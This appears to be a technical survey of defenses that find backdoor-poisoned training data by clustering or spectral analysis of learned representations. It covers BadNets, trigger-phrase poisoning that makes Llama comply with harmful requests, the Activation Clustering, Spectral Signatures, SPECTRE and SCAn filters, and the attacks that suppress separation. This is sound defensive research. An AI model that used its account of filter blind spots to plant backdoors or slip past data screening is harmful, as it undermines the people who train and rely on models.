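# The latent separability assumption in detecting poisoned training data

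## Poisoned training data, learned representations and the separability assumption

In backdoor poisoning, an attacker alters part of a model's training data so that the trained model works normally until its input contains a pattern the attacker chose. The planted behavior is called a backdoor, and the pattern that activates it is called a trigger. Training data often comes from the public web, contractors or crowdsourced labelers, and nobody can read all of it, so defenders have looked for ways to find the poisoned examples automatically. Many of the filters built since 2018 assume that a network trained on the data will represent poisoned and clean examples as separate groups, which clustering or outlier analysis can then find without anyone knowing the trigger. Much of the later research addresses the harder question of how well these filters work when the attacker knows about them.

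### A sticker and a phrase

The standard image example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They superimposed a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on pictures of stop signs in a set of 8,612 U.S. traffic-sign images, changed the labels of those pictures to "speed limit" and trained a sign detector on the mixture. "Speed limit" is the target class, the label that the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive. The detector's average accuracy on unaltered signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained on clean data, so a customer who checked average accuracy on ordinary photographs would have seen very little difference. The detector classified 90.3% of the stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with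 95% confidence.

Poisoning a language model works in much the same way, with a phrase in place of the sticker and a response in place of the label. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. Each poisoned example paired a harmful question that included a three-word trigger phrase with an answer that complied. In an equal number of examples, the harmful question lacked the phrase and the answer was a refusal. The rest of the data was harmless. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of the harmful requests that included the phrase and refused all of those that did not. It also behaved normally on 93% of similar-looking phrases.

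### Why a defender looks inside the network

An image classifier consists of a feature extractor f, which turns an input x into a vector of numbers f(x), and a final linear layer, which predicts the label from that vector. The vector f(x) is the latent representation of x. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie et al., 2022) uses this decomposition, and most filters work on f(x) or on the output of a nearby layer.

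Looking for odd examples among the raw inputs would be simpler, and two groups tried it. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) ran their outlier test directly on the pixels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The test failed, even when they switched off the random flips and shifts that would have moved the trigger around. Photographs of birds, for example, vary so much that a few changed pixels don't stand out. The same test worked on the representations from many of the network's later layers.

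In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) compared clustering raw images with clustering a network's activations on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They stamped a small pattern on images of each digit, labeled them as the next digit up, and then split each label's examples into two clusters. With 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the raw images sorted 58.6% of examples correctly into poisoned and clean, while clustering the activations of the last hidden layer sorted 99.97% correctly. With 33% poisoned, accuracy on the raw images rose to 90.8%.

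Earlier work had found evidence that the trigger leaves a trace inside the network. In one of the traffic-sign models, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present. But they found these neurons by comparing average activations on triggered and clean images, and a defender who could already tell the two apart would not need a filter.

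### The assumption and the reasons for it

Suppose that the defender has trained the network on the whole dataset, poison included. For each label c, collect the representations of all training examples that carry that label:

H(c) = { f(xᵢ) : yᵢ = c }

The labels yᵢ are the ones in the dataset, whether or not they are correct. As Qi and colleagues state it, the latent separability assumption is that H(t), the set for the target class t, contains two separate groups, one poisoned and one clean, while H(c) for every other label c forms a single homogeneous group. A filter needs a way to identify which H(c) contains two groups, separate them and choose which one to discard.

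The condition on the other classes can fail even without an attacker. A "warning sign" class that includes pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and road dips may well split into groups of its own. A fine-tuning set of questions and answers has no class labels, so the defender has to decide which examples to compare. The assumption is still in use. *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, a defense paper from July 2026, uses two clusters in latent space to tell poisoned from benign examples, though it takes them from a reference model trained during the defense.

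One intuition for why the groups separate is that the trigger must produce a strong signal to change the label. In a picture of a stop sign with a sticker on it, everything except the sticker favors the label "stop". To output "speed limit", the network has to give the sticker a signal large enough to outweigh the rest of the picture. Tran and colleagues add that training reinforces this amplification, because the trigger alone is a strong predictor of the label. Every poisoned example then carries a large component that no clean example has, which moves the poisoned group away from the rest.

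The other intuition is that a network can fit the poisoned examples with a shortcut, a rule that depends only on the trigger and has little or nothing to do with recognizing signs. In effect the network learns two unrelated tasks, and there is no obvious reason for it to represent their examples alike. Chen and colleagues reasoned similarly that the network gives clean and poisoned examples the same label for different reasons, and that its activations should reflect those reasons. They also expected poisoned examples to lie near their original class, and in a plot of one poisoned digit class they did.

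The two intuitions have slightly different implications. If the trigger is an overpowering signal, the representations of poisoned examples should be displaced far enough for an outlier test to detect them easily. If the model learns a separate rule for the trigger, the representations should differ somehow, but perhaps only by a small amount in a direction along which clean examples also vary. Neither intuition proves that the representations will separate, because both describe what training tends to do when the trigger reliably predicts the target label. An attacker controls part of the dataset and can make the trigger a less reliable predictor by adding examples that carry it but keep their correct labels. Later attacks used this method to suppress the separation.

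### What the attacker controls

Gu and colleagues assume that a customer outsources training to an attacker, who controls the entire process and may add samples, change the learning rate or set the weights by hand. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) describes a weaker adversary, who slips a few samples into the training set and has no access to the learning system. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defenses, similarly distinguishes poison-only attacks, which alter only the data, from training-control attacks, in which the attacker also trains the model or sets its training objective.

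A poison-only attacker may know a great deal, including the victim's architecture and training algorithm, as Tran and colleagues assume, but cannot change the training objective. An attacker who controls training can add a term to the objective that directly pushes poisoned and clean representations together, and Qi and colleagues cite half a dozen attacks of this kind. Those attacks show that a network can have a working backdoor and little visible separation, but not that ordinary training on poisoned data would ever produce such a network. A defender who filters training data also normally does the training. The poison-only attack is therefore the fairer test of the assumption.

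In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned examples, as with the stop signs. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) defines clean-label poisoning as an attack in which every poisoned example keeps its original label. For example, the attacker might put the sticker on pictures of real speed-limit signs, so that a human inspector finds nothing mislabeled. This weakens the intuition about strength, because the content of such a training picture already matches its label and the trigger has nothing to override. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) counts clean-label poison among the most difficult kinds for simple label checks and plain spectral filters.

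Clean-label poison can also separate from clean data. Qi and colleagues included one clean-label attack among six existing attacks on CIFAR-10, and its poisoned examples stood apart from the clean ones about as clearly as those of the other five. The strongest filter they tried removed all the clean-label poisoned examples. Overriding the true content therefore probably doesn't fully explain separation. The shortcut intuition fits this case better because it doesn't require the label to contradict the picture.

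### Measures

Four measures recur in the experiments.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of triggered test inputs on which the attacker's intended behavior occurs |
| Elimination rate | Share of poisoned examples that a filter removes |
| Sacrifice rate | Share of clean examples that a filter removes by mistake |
| Silhouette score | How distinct two groups of points are; values near 0 mean that they overlap |

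An attack success rate should be compared with a baseline, because even a network trained on clean data misclassifies some triggered images as the target class. In one test by Tran and colleagues, the baseline was 8.0%, so the 8.3% measured after filtering and retraining meant that the backdoor was gone.

Elimination and sacrifice rates only make sense together, because a filter that deletes everything eliminates all the poison. The elimination rate is a share of the poisoned images, while the sacrifice rate is a share of the much larger set of clean images. Qi and colleagues planted 150 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, and for one attack the spectral filter of Tran and colleagues removed 63.5% of the poisoned images and 4.3% of the clean ones. The training set has about 50,000 images, so the filter removed roughly 95 poisoned images and more than 2,000 clean ones.

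The poison fraction ε also depends on the set over which it is measured. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) defines it as M/N, for M poisoned examples in a dataset of N, but for a filter that works through one label at a time, the relevant set is H(t). The 250 poisoned images that Tran and colleagues used make up 5% of the target class but about 0.5% of the dataset.

The silhouette score is the average over all points of (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is a point's average distance to the other members of its own group and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. It can range from −1 to 1, although Qi and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1. Their scores are not comparable with those of Chen and colleagues, because the two papers group the points differently. Qi and colleagues compare the poisoned examples with the clean ones, which requires knowing which are poisoned, and report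 scores of 0.26 to 0.47 for the six existing attacks. Chen and colleagues compute the score for the two clusters that their algorithm finds, and suggest treating a class as poisoned if its score is above a threshold somewhere between 0.10 and 0.15.

### Three claims that can come apart

"Poison is separable" may mean that poisoned and clean representations differ, that a filter can find the difference without labels, or that removing what the filter finds disables the attack. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

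A researcher who knows which examples are poisoned can test whether they differ from clean ones by fitting a boundary between the two groups. Qi and colleagues did this with a support vector machine, a standard method for finding the best linear boundary, and still saw a reduced difference for attacks that had defeated every filter they tried. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026), which concerns models that reason in hidden vectors instead of words, includes a proposition that if the backdoor sometimes works and the model is sometimes right on clean inputs, some direction in the final representation separates at least one triggered input from one clean input. This guarantee may cover only one pair of inputs, and it depends on the two receiving different outputs. Poisoned and clean training examples in the target class share a label, so a network that fits them all gives them the same output,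 and the guarantee does not apply.

A probe built without labels can miss the difference between triggered and clean inputs. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* reports a spectral probe, which scores inputs along the direction in which their representations vary most. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random triggered input above a random clean one, was 0.992 when the backdoor was partly trained but 0.587 at full convergence; guessing would give 0.5. By then, the direction of greatest variation reflected differences between the ordinary classes. Another probe, also built without knowledge of the trigger, reached 0.985, so the low spectral score is poor evidence that the difference had vanished.

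The k-means algorithm that Chen and colleagues used returns two clusters when set to do so, whether or not the data is poisoned, so the defender has to judge whether the split is meaningful. In their warning-sign class, the two clusters matched the poisoned and clean examples perfectly, but the silhouette score was 0.09 both with and without poison, so the score could not distinguish the poisoned class from a clean one. Another of their tests, which retrained the network without the suspect cluster, could. A defender who relies on a plot can also miss a real separation. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025), a study of speech language models, includes a plot in which one attack's poisoned examples form no apparent cluster, but they may still differ in dimensions that a plot of a few principal components leaves out.

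Removing only part of the poison sometimes disables the attack. In one run by Tran and colleagues, the filter left 57 of 250 poisoned images in place, and after retraining the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. Results from Qi and colleagues give reason to doubt any general rule about how much removal is enough. The spectral filter removed 63.5% of the poison from ISSBA, an attack that gives each image its own trigger pattern, and 62.9% from TaCT, whose trigger works only on images from certain classes. About 55 poisoned images remained in each case, but after retraining ISSBA succeeded 1.1% of the time and TaCT 96.4%. Against the clean-label attack, the filter removed 94.4% of the poison, leaving eight or nine images on average, and the attack still succeeded 40.8% of the time. Qi and colleagues' figures are means over three runs, so one bad run could account for part of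 the 40.8%, but hardly for the gap between ISSBA and TaCT.

For language models, the number of poisoned examples a filter misses may matter more than the percentage it removes. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and found that attack success depended mainly on the absolute number of poisoned examples. When they trained GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German in response to a trigger, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80% at every dataset size. A filter that caught 90% of 1,000 such examples would leave 100, which would probably be enough to create a working backdoor.

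## How representation-based filters pick out suspect examples

Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE and SCAn, four filters published between 2018 and 2021, all rely on the separability assumption. Each starts from the sets H(c), which contain the representations that a network trained on the whole dataset gives to the examples of each label. A statistical test then marks some examples as suspect, and the defender can delete them and train a new network on the rest. Each filter uses a different test, so the poison must differ from the clean data in a different way for each filter to find it.

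To make the differences easier to follow, suppose that 1,000 training examples carry the same label and that each representation has only two coordinates. The 950 clean examples average zero on both axes, with a standard deviation of 10 along the first and 1 along the second. The 50 poisoned examples have the same spread, but the trigger shifts them by 8 along the second axis. A plot of the second coordinate alone would clearly reveal the poison, because nearly all the clean points lie between −3 and 3 and nearly all the poisoned ones between 5 and 11. But the defender doesn't know which axis to plot, and most of the variation in the class lies along the first.

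### Activation Clustering

Activation Clustering, the filter of Chen and colleagues, uses the activations of the network's last hidden layer. Those vectors can have thousands of coordinates, so the defender first compresses them. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) describes the compression as a projection onto the first k principal components, the directions along which the data varies most. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) instead uses ten independent components, directions chosen so that the data's coordinates along them are as statistically independent as possible, and reports that Chen and colleagues did the same.

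The defender then runs k-means with two clusters on each class. The algorithm picks two starting centers at random, assigns every example to the nearer one, and moves each center to the average of its examples. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The result approximates the split that minimizes the average squared distance between the examples and their cluster's center. Two runs can give different clusters if they start from different centers.

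K-means splits clean classes too, so the last step is to judge the split, either by its silhouette score or by retraining. In the retraining test, the defender trains a network without the suspect cluster and checks how it labels that cluster's examples. If the network labels most of the supposed speed-limit signs as stop signs, someone has probably changed their labels. This reasoning doesn't apply to clean-label poison. When Hayase and colleagues compared filters, they skipped the judging step by giving Activation Clustering an oracle that identified the cluster with the larger share of poison.

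The defender needs class labels but no clean examples and no estimate of the poison fraction. However, the difference between poisoned and clean examples has to be the most prominent division in the class, and in the artificial class it isn't. Separating the 50 poisoned points from the rest would lower the average squared distance by 0.05 × 0.95 × 8², or about 3, while cutting the class in half across the first axis would lower it by about 64. So k-means makes that cut and leaves about 25 poisoned examples on each side. No way of judging the clusters can correct this, because neither cluster is mostly poison. The shift would have to exceed about 37 for k-means to favor the correct split, even though a shift of 8 is already eight clean standard deviations along its own axis.

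This calculation applies to the version that uses principal components. Independent component analysis usually rescales the data before choosing directions, which can change the outcome.

### Spectral Signatures

The filter of Tran and colleagues has no clusters. It ranks the examples of a class along a single direction and deletes the most extreme. For each label, the defender goes through these steps:

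1. Compute the average representation μ̂ of the class and subtract it from every representation.
2. Find the top singular vector v of the centered representations, which is the unit vector along which they vary most.
3. Give each example the score τᵢ = ((f(xᵢ) − μ̂) · v)², its squared distance from the average along v.
4. Delete the examples with the highest scores, up to 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples that the class might contain.

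After doing this for every label, the defender retrains the network from a random initialization.

The reason to expect v to point toward the poison is that a displaced group adds variance in the direction of its displacement. If Δ is the difference between the clean and poisoned averages, the covariance of the mixed class is

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poison + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

and the last term adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along Δ. When that addition is large enough compared with the ordinary variation in the class, v lines up with Δ well enough to separate the groups, and Tran and colleagues prove a lemma to this effect. Their measurements show the addition at work. Mixing poisoned planes into the bird class raised its largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. Simpler scores did worse. The lengths of the representation vectors overlapped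 substantially between clean and poisoned images, and projections onto a random direction did not separate them either.

The filter requires class labels and an upper bound on the amount of poison, but no examples known to be clean. The defender doesn't have to know the target class, because the filter deletes examples from every class. With an upper bound of 150 poisoned images, it deletes 225 images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, or 2,250 in all, and at least 2,100 of them must be clean. This would explain why the filter removed more than 2,000 clean images in the test by Qi and colleagues.

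The defender also has to choose a layer. Tran and colleagues found that many of the later layers worked, and reported results for the second-to-last residual unit because the filter removed the most poison there on average. A real defender couldn't choose a layer this way, because doing so requires knowing which images are poisoned.

In the artificial class, the poison raises the variance along the second axis by about 3, to about 4. The variance along the first axis is 100, so v points along that axis, where poisoned and clean examples have the same distribution. The filter deletes the 75 points farthest out on that axis, and on average fewer than four of them are poisoned. About 5% of the class used for retraining would still be poisoned. v would turn toward the second axis only if the shift exceeded about 46.

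### Whitening

The difficulty in the example is one of units. A shift of 8 is enormous along an axis where clean examples vary by 1, but the filter compares it with an axis where they vary by 10. Whitening removes this discrepancy by rescaling the data so that, judged by some chosen covariance matrix Σ, every direction has variance 1. If μ is the corresponding mean, each representation h becomes

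h̃ = Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ)

If the defender knows the covariance of the clean examples, whitening divides the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. The mixed class then has variance 1 along the first axis and about 4 along the second, so the top singular vector points along the second axis, where the poisoned examples stand out clearly. Deleting 75 points by the same rule now removes all or nearly all of the 50 poisoned examples, along with about 25 clean ones.

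In practice the defender doesn't know the clean covariance, and the obvious substitute is the covariance of all 1,000 points. The variance along the second axis is about 4, so whitening divides that coordinate by about 2. Both axes now have variance 1, because the covariance used for whitening includes the poison's contribution. With equal variances there is no top direction, so the software returns an arbitrary vector.

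In two dimensions, this mistake makes only a score based on the top direction miss the poison. The poisoned points still lie about 3.8 from the mean, while clean points mostly lie within 2, so ranking the points by distance would find nearly all the poison. Even k-means would now make the correct split, though narrowly. These alternatives become much less reliable as the number of dimensions grows. In 100 dimensions, with the poison still shifted along only one of them, the shift measured along an arbitrary direction is about a tenth of the full displacement, or 0.38, while the clean standard deviation is about 1. The squared distance from the mean averages roughly 99 for clean points and 114 for poisoned ones, with a standard deviation of about 14, so ranking by distance would mix the two groups badly. Whitening with the clean covariance would change the averages to 100 and 164.

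### SPECTRE

Hayase and colleagues observed that in real networks, as in the artificial class, the poison often differs from the clean data along a low-variance direction, and that Spectral Signatures then scores examples along the wrong direction. Their filter, SPECTRE, compresses the representations of a class to k dimensions and robustly estimates the clean mean and covariance from the contaminated class. It uses these estimates to whiten the representations, then scores each example by how far it lies along the directions that still have excess variance. As in Spectral Signatures, the defender deletes 1.5 times the estimated number of poisoned examples and retrains.

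The robust estimator comes from earlier work in statistics and assumes that the clean representations follow a Gaussian distribution. It computes the covariance of the current points and searches for a quadratic function of the coordinates that varies much more from point to point than it would in a Gaussian with that covariance. If it finds one, it discards points with extreme values of the function where there are more of them than a Gaussian would produce, then repeats both steps. When it finds no such function, it returns the covariance of the remaining points. In the artificial class, about 5% of the points lie almost four standard deviations from the mean on the second axis, where a Gaussian would put fewer than two points in ten thousand. The estimator can therefore detect the contamination even after the poison has inflated the variance, and once it discards those points, the variance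 along that axis falls back to about 1. It discards them only to estimate the mean and covariance, and the scoring stage still covers the whole class.

SPECTRE compresses the representations first because its estimator needs on the order of d²/ε² examples, where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the poisoned fraction. The CIFAR-10 representations have 4,096 dimensions, and each class has about 5,000 images. If 5% of a class is poisoned, d²/ε² is almost 7 billion without compression and 160,000 after compression to k = 20 dimensions. The formula leaves out constant factors, but the gap is large enough that the theory is better understood as a motivation for SPECTRE than as a guarantee for classes of this size.

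If k is too small, the compression can discard the poison before whitening exposes it, because it keeps only the directions along which the contaminated class varies most. In the artificial class, k = 1 would keep only the first axis. If k is too large, the data includes low-variance directions along which the clean examples are far from Gaussian, and these distort the estimate. Hayase and colleagues report one attack for which k had to be at most 55 and another for which it had to be at least 85, so they try every k up to a maximum. For each one they run the filter, estimate a covariance from the examples that survive, whiten the whole class with it and compute the average outlier score. A high average suggests that the surviving examples are mostly clean and that the deleted ones stand far from them, so they keep the k with the highest average. In *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks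 in Continual Federated Learning*, Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) fixed k at 32 and called the compression less critical to the filter's performance. However, they were filtering the contributions of 50 participants at a time, a very different setting from a class of 5,000 images.

For the final score, the squared length of h̃ is one natural candidate and its squared projection on the top direction is another. SPECTRE interpolates between them with what Hayase and colleagues call the quantum entropy score:

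τᵢ = h̃ᵢᵀQh̃ᵢ / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

Here Σ̃ is the covariance of the whitened class, poison included, and ‖Σ̃‖ is its largest eigenvalue. A direction with variance 1, as expected for clean data, gets a weight of 1 in Q. The direction with the most excess variance gets e^α, and other directions get weights in between. When α = 0, the score is the squared length divided by k, and as α grows without limit, the score approaches the squared projection on the top direction. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which weights the top direction about 55 times as heavily as a direction with variance 1.

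The compromise matters because poisoned examples may be shifted along one direction or several. In one test with 500 poisoned images, filtering by the top-direction score left 118 in the data, and filtering by squared length left three. In another test with 62, the top-direction score left five and squared length left 22. The compromise, with α = 4, left none in the first test and five in the second.

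SPECTRE deletes examples from only one class, so the defender must also identify the target class. Hayase and colleagues run the search for k on every class and select the one with the highest average score. This identified the target correctly in all their experiments in which the attack worked more than a third of the time. But the procedure always selects exactly one class, so it selects one even when the dataset is clean, and it would miss a second backdoor aimed at a different class.

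### Why the covariance estimate has to be robust

The estimator discards some points in order to decide which points the filter should discard, and Wang and colleagues explain why something like this is necessary. They use SPECTRE in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. They prove that, under Gaussian assumptions, SPECTRE removes most of the poison if the groups are far enough apart. In an appendix, they construct cases that satisfy the same assumptions but defeat two simpler versions of the filter.

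In their construction, the clean examples have variance σ² in every direction except one, u, where the variance is only δσ² for some small δ. All the poisoned examples lie at a single point, at distance a from the clean average along u. The artificial class nearly fits this construction, with σ = 10, δ = 0.01 and a = 8, but its poisoned examples are spread out instead of sharing one point.

The first simpler version omits whitening. If σ grows while δ shrinks, the poison can stay many clean standard deviations away along u even as the direction of greatest variance becomes almost perpendicular to u. All the poison then lands near the middle of the clean examples when projected onto the direction of greatest variance. Its scores are low there, so the filter deletes only clean examples and the poison fraction rises. If the 50 poisoned points in the artificial class all sat at the same spot,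 the filter would delete 75 clean points and raise the poison fraction from 5% to 5.4%. This is a direct counterexample to Spectral Signatures, because the filter fails even though the two groups are well separated.

The second version whitens with the ordinary covariance of the contaminated data. Every direction then has the same variance, so the top direction is effectively random. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to u.

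The second counterexample is narrower than the first because it applies only to the top-direction score, and SPECTRE's own score with α = 4 also gives weight to other directions. In practice, whitening with the ordinary covariance sometimes works. Hayase and colleagues compared it with no whitening and with whitening by the robust covariance. In an attack with 125 poisoned images and a single-pixel trigger, the filter removed none of the poisoned images without whitening, 51 with the ordinary covariance and 124 with the robust one. In a clean-label attack, also with 125 poisoned images, the counts were 1, 125 and 125. In a third attack, with 500 poisoned images and a periodic pattern as the trigger, they were 457, 407 and 493, so the ordinary covariance did worse than no whitening. The robust estimate is therefore necessary for a guarantee that covers every case satisfying the assumptions,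 and it usually works better in practice, but the filter can find some poisoned images without it.

### SCAn

SCAn (statistical contamination analyzer) estimates its covariance from a small set of examples that the defender knows to be clean. Tang and colleagues designed it alongside TaCT, an attack whose trigger works only on certain classes, after finding that TaCT left poisoned and clean examples mixed together in a plot of the target class. They reasoned that an attacker who poisons one class has little influence over the others, so the defender can use those other classes to estimate how much variation is normal.

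The filter treats every representation as the sum of two parts:

r = μ_c + e

The identity μ_c is the same for every example in class c, while the variation e differs between examples. For a face-recognition network, the identity would correspond to the person and the variation to pose, lighting and expression. SCAn assumes that e has the same distribution in every class, since different people smile and turn their heads in much the same ways. The defender can then estimate S, the covariance of e, from the clean examples using expectation-maximization, an iterative statistical method.

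Next, the defender fits two models to each class. The first has a single group, and the second has two groups with separate centers but the same covariance S. To fit the second model, the defender assigns the examples to two groups at random, estimates the centers μ₁ and μ₂, and computes S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), the best direction for separating two such groups. The defender then reassigns each example according to which side of the boundary it falls on, and repeats the estimation and reassignment until the groups stop changing.

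The test statistic J measures how much the second group improves the fit. It is the sum, over all examples in the class, of

(r − μ_c)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ_c) − (r − μ_j)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ_j)

where μ_j is the center of the example's own group in the two-group model. Each term is a squared distance after whitening with S, so SCAn, like SPECTRE, measures displacement against clean variation. For the artificial class, if S has the clean variances of 100 and 1, splitting off the poison gives a J of about 3,000.

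A second center improves the fit to any class, so a large J does not prove contamination. For a clean class of 1,000 examples in two dimensions, J would be about 640. SCAn therefore compares the classes with one another. It standardizes each class's J, subtracts the median over all classes, and divides by a measure of spread based on the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from the median. It reports a class as contaminated if the absolute value of the result exceeds e² (about 7.39).

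That verdict applies to the class as a whole. To filter individual examples, the defender can use the two fitted groups, but must still decide which one to discard. In a version that checks inputs one at a time, Tang and colleagues treat the group with fewer known clean images as malicious.

SCAn needs some clean data but no estimate of the poison fraction. Tang and colleagues used 10% of each dataset as the clean set in their main experiments and found that 0.3% was enough against an attack on a single target class. The test still worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images in each class were poisoned. It needs more clean data if the attacker targets many classes, because the contaminated classes distort the comparison. With 1% of the data as the clean set, SCAn began to miss contaminated classes at eight triggers, each aimed at a different class. To handle 21 target classes out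 of the 43 in a traffic-sign dataset, it needed a clean set of 18%. If more than half the classes are targeted, the median describes contaminated classes, although Tang and colleagues found that such broad attacks also visibly reduced the model's accuracy and worked less well.

The assumption of shared variation is the more serious limitation. It is plausible for faces and for traffic signs of a single design, which differ mainly in angle, distance and light. It is less plausible for a mixed class such as the "warning sign" class of Chen and colleagues, which SCAn could report as contaminated even if it contains no poison. The test is also of little help to a defender with only two or three classes, which are too few to establish what is normal.

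### What the defender has to supply

All four filters require class labels. Their other requirements differ, and so does the separation that each can detect.

| Filter | Estimate of the amount of poison | Clean examples | Separation required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | No | No | Splitting off the poison must improve the fit more than any other division of the class |
| Spectral Signatures | Upper bound | No | The poison must add enough variance to determine the direction of greatest variation |
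| SPECTRE | Yes | No | The poison must lie several clean standard deviations away, along directions that survive compression |
| SCAn | No | Small set | Two groups must improve the fit much more than in most other classes, measured against ordinary variation |

The need to estimate the poison fraction is easy to overlook because published tests usually use the true value. Hayase and colleagues planted εn poisoned images and had each filter delete exactly 1.5εn, and Wang and colleagues set the assumed share of malicious participants equal to the true one. A defender with a dataset from the web doesn't know the true fraction. SPECTRE depends on it especially heavily because it uses the fraction in robust estimation and in choosing k, as well as in setting the number of deletions.

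If the defender misjudges how many images are poisoned, Spectral Signatures deletes too few images or too many. If 250 images in a CIFAR-10 class are poisoned and the defender allows for 50, the filter deletes 75 images from the class and leaves at least 175 poisoned ones, however well it ranks them. In tests by Qi and colleagues, about 55 remaining poisoned images were enough for the TaCT attack to work. A cautious defender who allows for 1,000 poisoned images per class has to delete 1,500 from every class, nearly a third of the dataset.

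## Theory: when separation is guaranteed and when detection is impossible

A defender who knows exactly how many examples are poisoned still needs a filter that ranks them above the clean ones. Tran and colleagues proved that the ranking in Spectral Signatures does this under a certain condition. Later researchers, however, argued that nobody can detect poison without making assumptions about the data, and proved that an attacker who trains the model can plant an undetectable backdoor.

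### The spectral separation lemma

The lemma treats the representations of one class as a mixture of two distributions. A share 1 − ε comes from a clean distribution with mean μ_D, and a share ε from a poisoned distribution with mean μ_W. Neither distribution has a variance above σ² in any direction. Let Δ = μ_D − μ_W, and let v be the direction along which the whole mixture varies most, which is the direction that Spectral Signatures uses for its scores. The condition is

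‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

If it holds, there is a distance t from the mean of the whole class, measured along v, such that less than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie beyond t and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples lie within it.

The proof begins by showing that v points largely along Δ. The gap between the two means contributes ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance in the direction of Δ, so the variance along v, being the largest, is at least that much. It is also at most σ² + ε(1 − ε)(v·Δ)². Combining the two bounds gives

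(v·Δ)² ≥ ‖Δ‖² − σ²/(ε(1 − ε))

Under the lemma's condition, the subtracted term is at most a third of ‖Δ‖², so the two means lie at least 2σ/√ε apart along v.

The rest follows from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a finite variance: at most 1/k² of the probability lies more than k standard deviations from the mean. At ε = 5%, for example, the lemma requires the means of the clean and poisoned groups to be 11σ apart, which leaves them at least 9.9σ apart along v. At 9.9σ, the clean group is centered about 0.5σ from the class mean, and the poisoned group about 9.4σ away on the other side. A cutoff 5σ from the class mean is then roughly 4.5σ from each center, so at most about 5% (1/4.5²) of each group falls on the wrong side of it.

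This example leaves almost no slack. The published proof neglects the small distance between the clean mean and the class mean. With that distance included, the constant 6 suffices only up to about ε = 5%, and at 10% it would have to be about 7.4. Tran and colleagues did not try to optimize the constant, and the correction doesn't change what the lemma means.

The lemma also doesn't guarantee that the filter removes all the poison, although Tran and colleagues describe it as essentially guaranteeing this when the top ε of the points are deleted. In a class of 5,000 images with 250 poisoned, the lemma allows up to 237 clean images to lie beyond the cutoff, and they could all score higher than the poisoned ones. The filter deletes 375 images, so in this worst case it would remove 138 poisoned images and leave 112. Real representations are unlikely to be arranged this way, but the lemma doesn't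 exclude it.

### How far apart the groups have to be

Taking square roots gives the distance the lemma requires, σ√(6/ε). A finite-sample version requires σ√(10/ε). For comparison, the last column of the table gives the distance at which two Gaussian groups with standard deviation σ in every direction would meet the same error limits, given unlimited data.

| Poisoned share of the class | Lemma | Finite-sample version | Two round Gaussian groups |
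|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7σ | 10σ | 3.4σ |
| 5% | 11σ | 14σ | 3.8σ |
| 1% | 24σ | 32σ | 5.0σ |
| 0.1% | 77σ | 100σ | 6.4σ |

The required distance grows quickly as the poison becomes rarer, and the attacker decides how rare it is. For p poisoned examples among n, the lemma's distance is σ√(6n/p). A hundred poisoned examples among 1,000 have to lie 7.7σ away, while the same hundred among 100,000 have to lie 77σ away. For language models, Souly and colleagues found that attack success depends mainly on the absolute number of poisoned examples, so a larger dataset would make the lemma's condition harder to meet without making the attack much harder.

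The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. Chebyshev's inequality allows for distributions with very heavy tails, which is why the values in the Gaussian column are much lower. The lemma also measures distance against the largest variance in any direction, even if that direction is unrelated to the poison. In the artificial class of the previous section, σ is 10, so the lemma would require a shift of 110, but the filter already succeeds once the shift is well above 46.

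The condition probably failed in some of the original experiments too. Tran and colleagues report that the poison moved the average representation by 6.2 units in a class of birds and by 7.3 in a class of cats. If they added 500 poisoned images to 5,000 clean ones, as in their plots, the distance between the poisoned and clean means was 11 times that shift, or about 68 units for the birds and 81 for the cats. The singular values they report for the clean classes imply a σ of about 17 for the birds and 14 for the cats. By this rough estimate, the means were 4.0σ and 5.6σ apart, while the lemma requires 8.1σ. Yet with 500 poisoned images, the filter never left more than seven of them in any of their runs on the same type of network.

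They also tried to increase σ by merging cats and dogs into a single "pets" class. The filter still removed every poisoned image in all eight runs that targeted this class. The merged class must have been more varied, but the network evidently still separated the poisoned images far enough from the clean ones.

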